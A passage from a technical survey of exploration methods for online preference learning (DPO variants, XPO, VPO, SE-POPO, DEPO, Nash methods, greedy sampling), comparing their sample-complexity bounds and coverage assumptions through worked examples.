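With many prompts, the learner also has to decide which prompts to use. If one prompt in 10,000 invites answers that cite sources, ordinary prompts will teach it very little about sources. Algorithm 2 in the paper handles both choices:

1. For each prompt, compute the centred design over its responses.
2. Subtract that design's average feature vector from the features of every response to the prompt.
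3. Compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all combinations of a prompt and a response, using the centred features. Keep only the frequency with which it picks each prompt.
4. Define a fixed sampler, $\pi_g$, which picks prompts with the frequencies from step 3 and responses with the designs from step 1.
5. Run DPO for two rounds. In each round, draw n pairs from an even mixture of $\pi_g$ and the current policy, and fit the new policy to that batch alone.

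$\pi_g$ does not depend on labels or the current policy, so the learner can compute it before training. Part of each batch comes from the design, so the method is online but no longer on-policy.

In the first section's two-response example, only about one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference policy is informative. The design gives the two responses equal probability, so the mixture gives the good one a probability of about 0.25. This makes about three in eight pairs informative from the first round.

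Kim and colleagues prove that under $\pi_g$ the uncertainty of every response to every prompt is at most d². One factor of d comes from the design over responses and the other from the choice of prompts. With a single prompt, step 3 involves no choice and the bound is d.

### Why two rounds are enough

The norm $\|v\|_V = \sqrt{v^\top V v}$ measures the size of a parameter error $v$ under the covariance $V$. Half of the first round's mixture is $\pi_g$, so the usual analysis of the DPO fit gives $\|\hat\theta_1-\theta^*\|_{V(\pi_g)} \le \varepsilon$ once $n$ is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. The reference policy does not affect this bound, however badly it covers the target.

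The bound on uncertainty then turns this average error into a statement about every single response:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\hat\pi_1(y|x)} \;\le\; 2\,\|\hat\theta_1-\theta^*\|_{V(\pi_g)}\cdot d \;\le\; 2d\varepsilon.$$

If ε is at most 1/d, no response is more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely under the target as under the new policy, so coverage is now a small constant. In the second round, the current policy supplies the other half of the mixture, so an error that is small under the sampler's covariance is also small under the target's covariance.

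Theorem 4.4 states the result. If βR is of constant order and ε is at most of order 1/d, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\|\hat\theta_2-\theta^*\|_{V(\pi^*)} \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{when}\qquad n \gtrsim \frac{dR^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta,$$

up to further logarithmic factors. The d is the number of parameters to fit. The R² arises because labels carry information about rewards, and θ is the reward's coefficients divided by β, which is of order 1/R here.

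This norm is the typical error in the policy's log-probabilities over responses sampled from the target policy. Errors in features that never vary across those responses do not add to the norm. Close to the target, the KL divergence is about half the square of the norm, so a norm of ε gives a shortfall in KL-regularised reward of about βε²/2.

The choice of norm also removes λ, the target's smallest feature variance, from the bound. The analysis of on-policy DPO needed λ to convert each round's error into the distance that bounded the next round's coverage, whereas here the design bounds coverage directly. Bounding the ordinary distance to θ* would still require λ.

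With d = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 100,000 comparisons per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. For on-policy DPO, the general bound $e^{2R}$ on initial coverage is about 485 million. Doubling R multiplies the number of comparisons the design needs per round by 4 and the coverage bound by about 485 million.

The design could also reach error ε in one round. After the first round, the error in the target's norm is already at most dε, so a single batch d² times as large would reduce it to ε. The second round avoids this d² increase by collecting data where the target puts its probability.

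Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompts could lower the bound on uncertainty from d² to order d. They suggest that this would remove the factor of d from the sample size. But in their proof that factor comes from fitting d parameters, and the d² bound affects only the requirement that ε be at most of order 1/d. As the proof stands, a better design would relax that requirement to order $1/\sqrt d$ and leave the $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the sample size unchanged.

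### The price of a design

To compute $\pi_g$, the learner needs the features of every response to every prompt. It must also solve a separate design problem for each prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether it could avoid this. Standard algorithms find a nearly optimal design in few steps, but each step requires finding the response with the greatest uncertainty. When responses are free text, this means searching over all possible strings.

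A learner could generate a pool of, say, 50 candidate responses per prompt and compute the design over the pool. This takes little compute, but it brings back the coverage problem because the design can only rebalance responses already sampled from some policy. A response with probability 0.001 has about a 5% chance of being in the pool.

The theory also assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model on every pair. Designs favour responses with extreme features, and some of these may be text nobody would want from a language model. The theorem assumes that people's judgements between two strange answers are informative about their preferences between two ordinary ones, but whether they are is an empirical question.

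### A new exploration policy every round

An earlier method, from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), aims to collect informative comparisons during training. It trains two policies side by side. The main policy is the best guess from all the labels so far. The other, called the enhancer, is trained only to make the data more useful, so its own quality doesn't matter. Each comparison pairs a response from one policy with a response from the other.

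In every round, the learner picks the enhancer whose average features are most uncertain relative to the main policy's, given all earlier comparisons. The choice is constrained so that β times the enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy does not exceed this uncertainty. With high probability, the target satisfies the constraint in every round.

The proof limits how many rounds can have large uncertainty. Each batch collected in an uncertain direction reduces the uncertainty there in later rounds, and there are only d independent directions. A standard lemma therefore limits the number of rounds with large uncertainty to about d, up to a logarithmic factor. After slightly more rounds than that, at least one round must have had little uncertainty about even the most uncertain permitted policy. The target was among the permitted policies, so the main policy in that round was nearly as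 good as the target.

To come within ε of the best KL-regularised reward, the theorem requires about d log d rounds, each with a batch of order $d/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, or order $d^2/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$ in total. Here κ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a reward gap of βR. At βR = 1, κ is about 0.2, so the $1/\kappa^2$ factor multiplies the total by about 26. With ten features, the theorem's formula gives 36 rounds. The theorem guarantees that one of the resulting policies is good, and the learner has to test them on held-out data to find out which.

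No coverage assumption appears here either. Kim and colleagues present their two rounds as an improvement on the earlier method, which needs about d rounds and a new enhancer in each. This is possible because uncertainty in the linear class depends on features and not on labels, so a learner that knows every feature can plan its exploration at the start. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons under the earlier bound, but about twice as many under Theorem 4.4, where the shortfall is proportional to ε².

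The enhancer is also hard to put into practice because nobody has a formula for the uncertainty of a neural network. Xiong and colleagues list substitutes that developers use, such as pairing checkpoints from different stages of training, changing the sampling temperature, or generating several responses and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest. The theorem covers none of these substitutes, which explore only near the current policy. For example, keeping the best of eight responses can raise a response's probability from 0.1% to at most 0.8%.

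Xiong and colleagues also analyse a simpler option, in which the reference policy replaces the enhancer. This requires no uncertainty calculation, but the learner then needs an existing dataset that covers the target.

### Samplers that speed up gradient descent

Both methods so far assume that the learner fully minimises the loss in each round. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) instead study how the sampler affects the number of gradient steps needed. They give every response its own parameter, keep rewards between 0 and 1, and assume that the learner knows the exact gradient of the expected DPO loss. They measure the error after T steps as the largest difference, for any pair of responses, between the true reward gap and the gap in the policy's implicit reward.

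If the learner draws both responses uniformly from all possible responses, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes a fixed share of the error. Shi and colleagues give a three-response problem in which uniform sampling converges no faster than linearly.

The obstacle is the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. An error in the reward gap affects the gradient in proportion to the curve's slope at that gap. The slope is steep for evenly matched pairs and shallow for lopsided ones, so no single learning rate can correct every pair at once. The remedy is to draw lopsided pairs more often, in proportion to one over the slope. For a reward gap z,

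$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

A mixture of two samplers produces these proportions. The first draws both responses uniformly, which accounts for the constant 2. The second draws one response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other with probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, which accounts for the exponentials. The slopes then cancel, so one step removes the whole first-order error and leaves an error of the order of its square.

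The true reward is unknown, so the usable version uses the current policy's implicit reward instead. After $T$ steps, its error is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which is quadratic convergence. After five steps, the bound is about 0.0000002, compared with 0.07 for uniform sampling.

### Exact gradients already contain the answer

These rates count gradient steps, which do not correspond to a fixed number of labels. The exact gradient averages over all pairs of responses, of which there are 499,500 for 1,000 responses, and uses the exact probability that people prefer one response in each pair to the other. Each probability fixes a reward gap, so 999 well-chosen ones would be enough to calculate the target without any training. The theorem describes how fast an optimiser converges when it already has these probabilities, and does not cover sample complexity, which is the number of labels needed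 to estimate them.

Assuming exact gradients also hides the failure that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO, in which the learner draws only pairs of identical responses. The exact gradient includes the informative pair at its true weight, however small, so the same learner would start moving towards the target at once.

Shi and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients. If the noise after rescaling has size s below 1/576, their mixed samplers converge linearly to a root-mean-square error of 14s in about log(1/s) steps. The guarantee does not extend below that level. They prove no lower bound for uniform sampling with noise, so the gap between the samplers is proved only for exact gradients.

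Reducing the noise requires more labels. When the learner draws pairs uniformly, each response appears in a smaller share of them as the number of possible responses grows. Keeping s fixed therefore requires a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of possible responses, which rules the method out for text.

For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. Some of the data consists of ordinary on-policy pairs. In the remaining pairs, one response is drawn from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates what the policy has learned so far, and the other from one proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, which is halfway between the current and reference policies. Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and both distributions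 reduce to the reference policy, so any early exploration would have to come from the sampling temperature.

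## Adding an exploration bonus to DPO

The enhancer and the optimal design both rely on a measure of the learner's uncertainty about each response, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Xie and colleagues avoid this calculation with Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss. XPO's guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with coverability, the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution would give.

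### Optimism in the face of uncertainty

Optimism is a standard rule for exploration in reinforcement learning. Among all the explanations that fit the data so far, the learner picks the one under which it could earn the highest reward and acts as if it were true. If the explanation is true, the learner earns a high reward; otherwise, the learner soon collects data that contradict it and moves on to another.

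In DPO, every policy in the class is an explanation of this kind, because it implies a reward function for which it would be the target. The learner also needs to know how much each explanation offers. Any policy falls short of the target by β times its KL divergence from the target, so if π were the target, the reference policy would fall short by

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

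This is π's implied gain over the reference policy. An optimistic learner favours policies with a large implied gain, as long as they also fit the labels.

### The extra term in the loss

XPO starts at the reference policy. In each round it draws a response y from the current policy and a second response ỹ from the reference policy, and asks for a label. It then refits on all the data:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\mathcal{L}_t(\pi) + \alpha\sum_{i\le t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i|x_i)\Big\}.$$

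Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the DPO loss on the first t pairs, and α sets the strength of the bonus. After T rounds, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies does best on validation data.

The new term lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy. The average of $\log\pi(\tilde y|x)$ over these responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ plus a constant, so adding α times this average to the loss is the same as subtracting α/β times the implied gain. If much better responses exist, the target must shift probability to them from the reference policy's usual responses.

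In the two-response problem with β = 0.05, the first pair is two copies of the worse response 84% of the time. When this happens, the DPO loss cannot separate the reference policy from the target. The worse response has log-probability −0.09 under the reference policy and −7.6 under the target, so any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the target. The next pair then has a 92% chance of containing both responses.

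The labeller picks the worse response in 38% of such pairs. One such label raises the target's DPO loss by 0.28 relative to the reference policy's. With α = 0.01, the bonus is only 0.15 after two rounds, so the learner goes back to the reference policy. Each further duplicate of the worse response adds 0.075 to the bonus, and after two of them the learner returns to the target. Online DPO would not return to it, because it has no exploration bonus.

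Optimism can also be mistaken. Suppose the rare response has reward 0 instead of 1, and the policy class also contains the target policy for that reward. In each round, the optimistic policy then scores about 0.11 worse than the correct one on the labels, but gains about 5.9α from the bonus. If α is below 0.019, the learner eventually settles on the correct policy. If α is larger, it keeps producing the bad response however many labels it collects.

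### The guarantee

Theorem 3.1 in the paper assumes that the target is in the class and that no policy in the class is too far from the reference policy:

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{\beta}\quad\text{for every policy and response.}$$

In the linear softmax class, $V_{\max}$ is at most 2βR. With a suitable α, after T rounds and with probability at least 1 − δ,

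$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Each round uses one comparison, so reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\,(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^2e^{4R_{\max}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The bound contains neither the coverage of the reference policy nor $e^{1/\beta}$.

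### The proof

**Splitting the shortfall.** The target's implicit reward differs from the true reward by the same constant for every response to a prompt. The proof can therefore average that constant over reference responses instead of the target's own, which are unknown. This gives an exact formula for the shortfall of any policy π:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi) = \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\Delta_\pi(y,\tilde y)\big].$$

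The bracketed term is the available gain minus the gain that π implies, so it is positive only if π underestimates the available gain. $\Delta_\pi(y,\tilde y)$ is the error in π's implicit reward gap between the two responses.

In the two-response problem, the second term is zero for a learner stuck at the reference policy, because both responses come from the same distribution and the errors cancel on average, so the whole shortfall of 0.33 is in the first term. Duplicate pairs do not reduce that term under plain DPO, but the bonus acts on it directly.

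The second term concerns responses from the current policy, while the data came from earlier policies. Let μ be the distribution that achieves the coverability of the class, so that no policy in the class gives a response $y$ probability greater than $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu(y)$. Call a response unfamiliar until the probabilities that successive policies have given it add up to $C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu(y)$. While it is unfamiliar, the policies can give it at most $2C_{\text{cov}}\,\mu(y)$ in total. Summing over all responses, the total probability given to unfamiliar responses across all rounds is at most $2C_{\text{cov}}$. For a class with coverability 2, this is equivalent to at most four rounds in which every response is unfamiliar.

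Once a response is familiar, earlier policies have sampled it often enough for the squared error on past pairs to limit the error on new ones. The proof uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to bound the new error in terms of the past error, with a further overhead of order $C_{\text{cov}}\log T$ over the whole run. This type of proof is called a potential argument because it limits how often something can happen by tracking a quantity that each occurrence uses up.

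**Fitting the labels.** XPO's policy minimises the combined loss, so it does at least as well on that loss as the target. With high probability, this gives

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_t-\log\pi^*\big] + \kappa\,\big(\text{mean squared gap error on past pairs}\big) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{t} + \frac{\alpha V_{\max}}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{t}},$$

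where κ is of order $(V_{\max}+R_{\max})^{-2}e^{-4R_{\max}}$. The factor κ converts errors in the chance of winning into errors in reward, and it is tiny when some reward gaps are large.

**Choosing the size of the bonus.** Averaged over rounds, the pieces add up to a shortfall of about

$$\frac{\alpha\,C_{\text{cov}}}{\beta\kappa} + \frac{\beta\log|\Pi|}{\alpha T},$$

plus smaller terms. A large α makes the first part large, because the learner tolerates a worse fit to the labels. A small α makes the second part large, because the learner can stay pessimistic for too long. The two are equal when α is of order $\beta\sqrt{\kappa\log|\Pi|/(T\,C_{\text{cov}})}$, and this choice gives the theorem. It depends on the number of rounds, the reward range and the coverability, and the last two are unknown for a language model. In practice α is another setting to tune.

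### Why the two responses come from different policies

The formula for the shortfall compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Sampling pairs this way measures exactly the error that the proof has to control, and the same reference responses are also used to compute the bonus.

Another advantage of a fixed second sampler is that the proof needs coverability only of single responses, not of pairs. The proof uses the ratio of a pair's current probability to its earlier probability. The second response always comes from the same distribution, so its probability cancels from this ratio.

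Xie and colleagues also allow the second sampler to be any other fixed sampler, or a random draw from all the policies so far. When the sampler changes, they state the bound using a more general quantity, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how often a policy can fit all the earlier comparisons and still be wrong about the next ones. They prove that coverability bounds this coefficient only when the second sampler is fixed.

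### Coverage in the two-response problem

In the two-response problem, coverability is at most 2, while density-ratio coverage is about $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. $V_{\max}$ stays near 3/8 as β shrinks. If $R_{\max}=1$ and we ignore constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a shortfall of 1/8 after about 13,000 rounds for every small β.

Online DPO can go $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds without progress, which exceeds 13,000 once β is below about 0.012 and reaches 36 billion at β = 0.005. When β is above about 0.012, the theorem and the lower bound together don't show that XPO needs fewer rounds than online DPO. XPO does much better here than its guarantee, since the bonus usually selects the target after the first pair.

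### What the theorem still assumes

The argument still requires realizability. If the target is outside the policy class, the comparison with the target's loss in the third step fails, and the method could select a policy with a large implied gain but a poor fit.

Without the bound on log-ratios, the learner could reduce the loss without limit by giving the sampled reference responses ever smaller probabilities. The DPO loss would not prevent this, because it stays the same when the probabilities of both responses in a pair shrink by the same factor. Engineers can at least measure and control $V_{\max}$ during training, and it enters the convergence bound only as a polynomial factor.

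The exponential in the reward range has a larger effect on the number of comparisons needed. The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in the error becomes $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the number of comparisons, which is about 55 at $R_{\max}=1$ and about 490 million at $R_{\max}=5$. Xie and colleagues treat this factor as a constant when they summarise the sample complexity as $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$. They call it intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, but later work contradicts this.

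The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the new loss. In the linear softmax class, the DPO loss is convex in the parameters, but the log-probability of a response is concave, so their sum is generally neither convex nor concave. The loss becomes convex again when β is larger than about $R_{\max}$, but exploration is least useful in that range because the reference policy's coverage coefficient for the target is at most about 2.7.

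### Coverability is still a coverage assumption

Coverability removes the starting model from the bound, but the bound is useful only if the policy class has low coverability. Suppose the responses are the million six-digit codes, only one code is right, and for every code the class contains a policy that produces it 90% of the time. In the form that sums each response's highest probability across the class, coverability is at least 900,000. The learner has to search through the codes, because comparing two wrong ones gives no hint about which of the others is right.

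A good starting model does not reduce the 900,000 in XPO's bound, because it does not change the policy class or its coverability. Yet if the reference policy already writes the right code 10% of the time, density-ratio coverage is only 9 and an on-policy learner samples the right code almost immediately. The theorem is therefore useful when the reference policy is bad and the class is small or highly structured, but it can poorly describe training that starts from a good model.

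The sequential extrapolation coefficient improves on coverability when the reward has structure. For rewards linear in $d$ features, Xie and colleagues show that the coefficient is of order $d$ up to logarithms, however many responses there are. If each correct digit earned partial credit, 60 features (ten digits in each of six positions) would describe the reward, and the coefficient would be about 60 instead of nearly a million. With $d$ features, the number of comparisons is of order $R_{\max}^2e^{4R_{\max}}d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

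The optimal design from the previous section also replaces the dependence on coverage with a dependence on dimension, but it requires knowing the features of every response in advance. XPO never computes features and uses them only in its analysis. It is unknown whether a language model's policy class has a small coefficient of this kind.

### The same bonus from another direction

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same term independently. Their method, VPO, starts from a reward model and adds a bonus for rewards under which the best policy would score highly:

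$$\hat r = \arg\min_r\Big\{\text{label loss}(r) - \alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big\}.$$

As written, this has no solution. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the label loss unchanged and raises the best score by 100. Cen and colleagues fix the constant by requiring the average reward under a chosen calibration policy to be zero. The closed-form solution then turns the best score into

$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

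where $\pi_r$ is the best policy for r. The learner no longer needs a separate reward model or an inner maximisation. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the bonus has the same form as XPO's. VPO differs from XPO in drawing both responses from the current policy.

Reversing the sign of the bonus turns optimism into pessimism. The loss then raises the probability of the calibration policy's responses, much as DPO+SFT adds a supervised term to keep an offline learner near responses that the data cover. The same formula therefore works for both online and offline learning. Overestimating rewards helps an online learner because it can still check them, but an offline learner has no way to correct an overestimate.

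Cen and colleagues prove their guarantees for linear rewards, and these guarantees depend on the feature dimension d instead of the coverability used for XPO. Xie and colleagues report that the online guarantee in the May 2024 version of Cen and colleagues' paper also depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

### Removing the exponential in the reward range

The factor $e^{R_{\max}}$ comes from lopsided comparisons, as it does for offline methods. If two candidate responses have rewards 6 and 8 and the second sampler produces a response with reward 0, both candidates beat it almost every time, and it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better candidate wins 88% of the time, so a few dozen labels are enough.

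*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* criticises XPO's choice of sampler on these grounds. When the reference policy is weak, the current policy soon beats it almost every time, and further comparisons teach the learner very little. The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the second sampler at intervals:

1. Start with the reference policy as the second sampler.
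2. Run T rounds, each comparing one response from the current policy with one from the sampler. The DPO loss includes a bonus for policies with a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
3. Use an even mixture of the resulting policies as the next sampler.
4. Repeat for about $R_{\max}$ intervals.

The bonus is optimistic about win rates instead of rewards. Errors in win rates are easier to control because the learner observes wins directly and doesn't have to divide by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The hard part is turning a good win rate into a good reward. A lemma shows that if a response's reward exceeds that of the sampler's response by at most 1, its reward shortfall against the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its win-rate shortfall. This conversion introduces only a polynomial factor, but it requires a sampler that is already good.

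Repeating the intervals produces a sampler close enough to the best policy for the lemma to apply. If the sampler's reward is far below the best policy's, the best policy beats it nearly every time. A learner that almost matches this win rate must also beat the sampler well over half the time, so its reward is higher than the sampler's by at least a constant. Each interval therefore raises the sampler's reward by at least a constant until the lemma applies. The number of intervals grows with $R_{\max}$, whereas a single run against the reference policy could take a number of rounds exponential in $R_{\max}$.

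The final theorem gives a sample complexity of order $d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The two factors compare as follows, without constants:

| Reward range | How often the best response beats the worst | Factor in XPO's bound, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | Factor in SE-POPO's bound, $R_{\max}^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55 | 1 |
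| 3 | 95% | 160,000 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | $2\times10^{17}$ | 10 million |

The theorem supports the claim to have removed the exponential, but under different assumptions from XPO's. Its coverage quantity is d, the dimension of a linear preference model in which the probability that one response beats another is linear in features of the pair. Under Bradley-Terry, that probability is a nonlinear function of the difference in reward, so a reward that is linear in a few features does not give win probabilities that are linear in the same features. d can therefore be much larger than the number of features that describe the reward. An appendix extends the result to a more general complexity measure.

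The guarantee also still depends on the reference policy. The win-rate bound contains β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy, and the theorem assumes that this divergence is moderate. That assumption is much weaker than a bound on the density ratio, because a response with reference probability $e^{-100}$ contributes at most 100 to the divergence. But the theorem also requires β to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, so β must be below about 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. The theorem measures the shortfall in plain reward, so it does not describe learning a KL-regularised target at a fixed β of 0.1.

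SE-POPO holds the second sampler fixed long enough to analyse, then replaces it with a better one. If the sampler changes with every update, both responses can become too concentrated, as in the earlier example of one unlucky label, but a sampler that never changes can become too weak to provide useful comparisons. Offline methods cannot replace the sampler in this way, which is consistent with the conjecture that they cannot avoid an exponential dependence on the reward range.

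### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO contain no explicit record of which kinds of response the learner has already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add one. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by the difference ψ between the two responses' features and keeps a running matrix $V_t=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top$. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

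$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},$$

which is large in directions that earlier pairs rarely explored. DEPO adds this uncertainty to the predicted reward gap inside SE-POPO's bonus. For a language model, the features are averages of the network's last hidden layer over the response, projected down to 512 numbers.

The regret bound is for win rates against the sampler, summed over T rounds. Its coverage quantity is γ, the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction, over every pair of policies that the algorithm could reach. Leaving out logarithms and a term that does not involve the features, the bound is

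$$e^{O(S)}\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac T\gamma}+\frac1{\gamma^2}\right),$$

where S limits the largest reward gap. Without any assumption about γ, the corresponding bound is $e^{O(S)}d\sqrt T$.

Under Zhang and colleagues' own assumptions, the first bound can improve only constants and logarithms, although they present it as an improvement for tasks with diverse data. They limit each feature difference to length 1, so the average squared differences over d perpendicular directions sum to at most 1, and γ is at most 1/d. Substituting γ = 1/d gives $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}=d\sqrt T$, which matches the bound obtained without assuming diverse data, and any smaller γ gives a worse bound.

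Assuming a large γ would also assume away the exploration problem. In the two-response problem, pairs from the reference policy have an average squared difference of about $2e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, so γ is exponentially small before the learner has explored anything. The $d\sqrt T$ bound avoids this, but it again depends exponentially on the reward range.

The version that Zhang and colleagues train is further from the theory. It uses stored responses to avoid generating new text for the bonus, so their uncertainty no longer depends on the policy and affects only how strongly each response changes the policy. When a response's probability has not changed since the start, more uncertainty makes that change smaller, because the sigmoid is steepest at zero. As printed, the training objective also raises the probability of the sampler's responses, whereas XPO's bonus lowers it.

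### Exploration when preferences form cycles

All these bonuses depend on a reward function. When preferences form cycles, no reward function fits them, so there is no highest reward to be optimistic about. Nash methods instead look for an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat once the KL penalty is applied to both sides. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies exploration in this setting.

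They first show that giving up the reward model does not remove the coverage problem. Iterative Nash preference optimisation (INPO) updates the policy in small steps and samples new pairs as it goes. For some problem that meets the paper's assumptions, if INPO draws n pairs per round and

$$4n(T+1)\le\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the first T rounds stays a constant distance from equilibrium. At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this allows about 900 million pairs without success.

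Their remedy, ENPO, separates the two functions that XPO's bonus combines. The policy update includes a term, with the opposite sign to XPO's, that raises the probability of the learner's own recent responses. This term keeps updates stable by holding each policy near the previous one. A separate explorer policy supplies the optimism. The learner picks the explorer on whose responses its current policy could still disagree most with some alternative policy, relative to how tightly past pairs limit that disagreement. Each new pair contains one response from the explorer and one from an earlier policy.

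The explorer resembles the enhancer from iterative preference learning, but its task is harder because an equilibrium policy has to hold up against every opponent, including those whose responses the learner has never sampled. Finding high-quality responses is not enough if an opponent could exploit a part of the game that the data do not cover.

ENPO's regret bound contains a version of the sequential extrapolation coefficient for games, written $\text{SEC}_{\text{NLHF}}$. For small β, the explicit factors give a total regret of order

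$$\frac{V}{\beta^2}\sqrt{\text{SEC}_{\text{NLHF}}\;T},$$

where V limits the log-ratios as $V_{\max}$ does for XPO. This ignores logarithms and a separate term for approximation error in the policy class. The exponential in 1/β has become a power, but the class must still have a small coefficient. It must also contain, at least until the policy is close to equilibrium, the exact result of every update step.

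The algorithm uses far more labels than rounds. In round t, it re-estimates how often each stored response beats the current policy, which takes about t³ labels, so T rounds take about T⁴/4 in total. Since the average regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$, halving it takes four times as many rounds and 256 times as many labels. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch sizes, and they suggest that better sampling could reduce them.

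A second algorithm, BENPO, reduces total regret to order $d_{\mathcal P}\log(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)/\beta$. Here $\mathcal P$ is a finite class of candidate preference models, and $d_{\mathcal P}$ is its eluder coefficient, another measure of how often a learner that fits the old comparisons can still be wrong about new ones. BENPO fits a preference model explicitly and needs an oracle to solve the estimated game in every round. It also has to find the most uncertain individual response, which requires the same search over all possible strings that makes optimal designs impractical for text.

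## Relying on the KL penalty to bound the coverage ratio

XPO's exploration bonus is hard to tune and usually makes the loss non-convex. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner can omit the bonus and still have total regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Their algorithm, greedy sampling, draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy in each round. It then fits a reward function to all the labels so far, and the next policy is the one that would be the target if that reward function were correct. The algorithm is greedy because the learner acts on its best estimate without allowing for uncertainty, although the policy is still random. With Bradley-Terry labels and matching classes of rewards and policies, this is XPO with the bonus set to zero. The method is online, but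 it is not on-policy because one response in each round comes from the reference policy.

### How far a candidate can move

Wu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner considers only reward functions in this range. By the closed-form solution, the policy for a candidate reward f satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_f(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{e^{f(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{f(x,y')/\beta}\big]}.$$

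The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. The denominator is an average of such numbers, so it lies in the same range. Every candidate policy therefore gives each response a probability between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. Without a KL penalty there is no such limit, because the best policy puts all its probability on the best response.

Two candidates can differ from each other by more, up to a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. They reach this maximum when one raises the probability of a rare response as far as the penalty allows and the other lowers it as far as the penalty allows.

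### From the ratio to the regret bound

Let $\Delta_t(y,\tilde y)$ be the error in the fitted reward gap between two responses at round t. The proof for Bradley-Terry labels has four steps:

1. The target maximises the KL-regularised reward, so a small error in the fitted reward costs only its square. The shortfall in round t is at most $\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t(y,\tilde y)^2]$, where ỹ comes from the reference policy and y from an intermediate policy, whose reward function is a weighted average of the fitted and true ones.
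2. A good fit to the labels keeps the total squared error on past pairs to order log(NT/δ), where N is the number of candidate rewards. The squared error on a new pair is at most this amount times the pair's squared uncertainty, defined below.
3. The learner never samples from the intermediate policy. But that policy and the current one are both candidates, so replacing one with the other multiplies the average by at most $e^{2/\beta}$.
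4. The pairs are now the ones the learner draws, and the eluder dimension limits their total squared uncertainty over all rounds.

The logarithm comes from the square in the first step. If errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, their sum over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt T$, while the sum of their squares grows like $\log T$.

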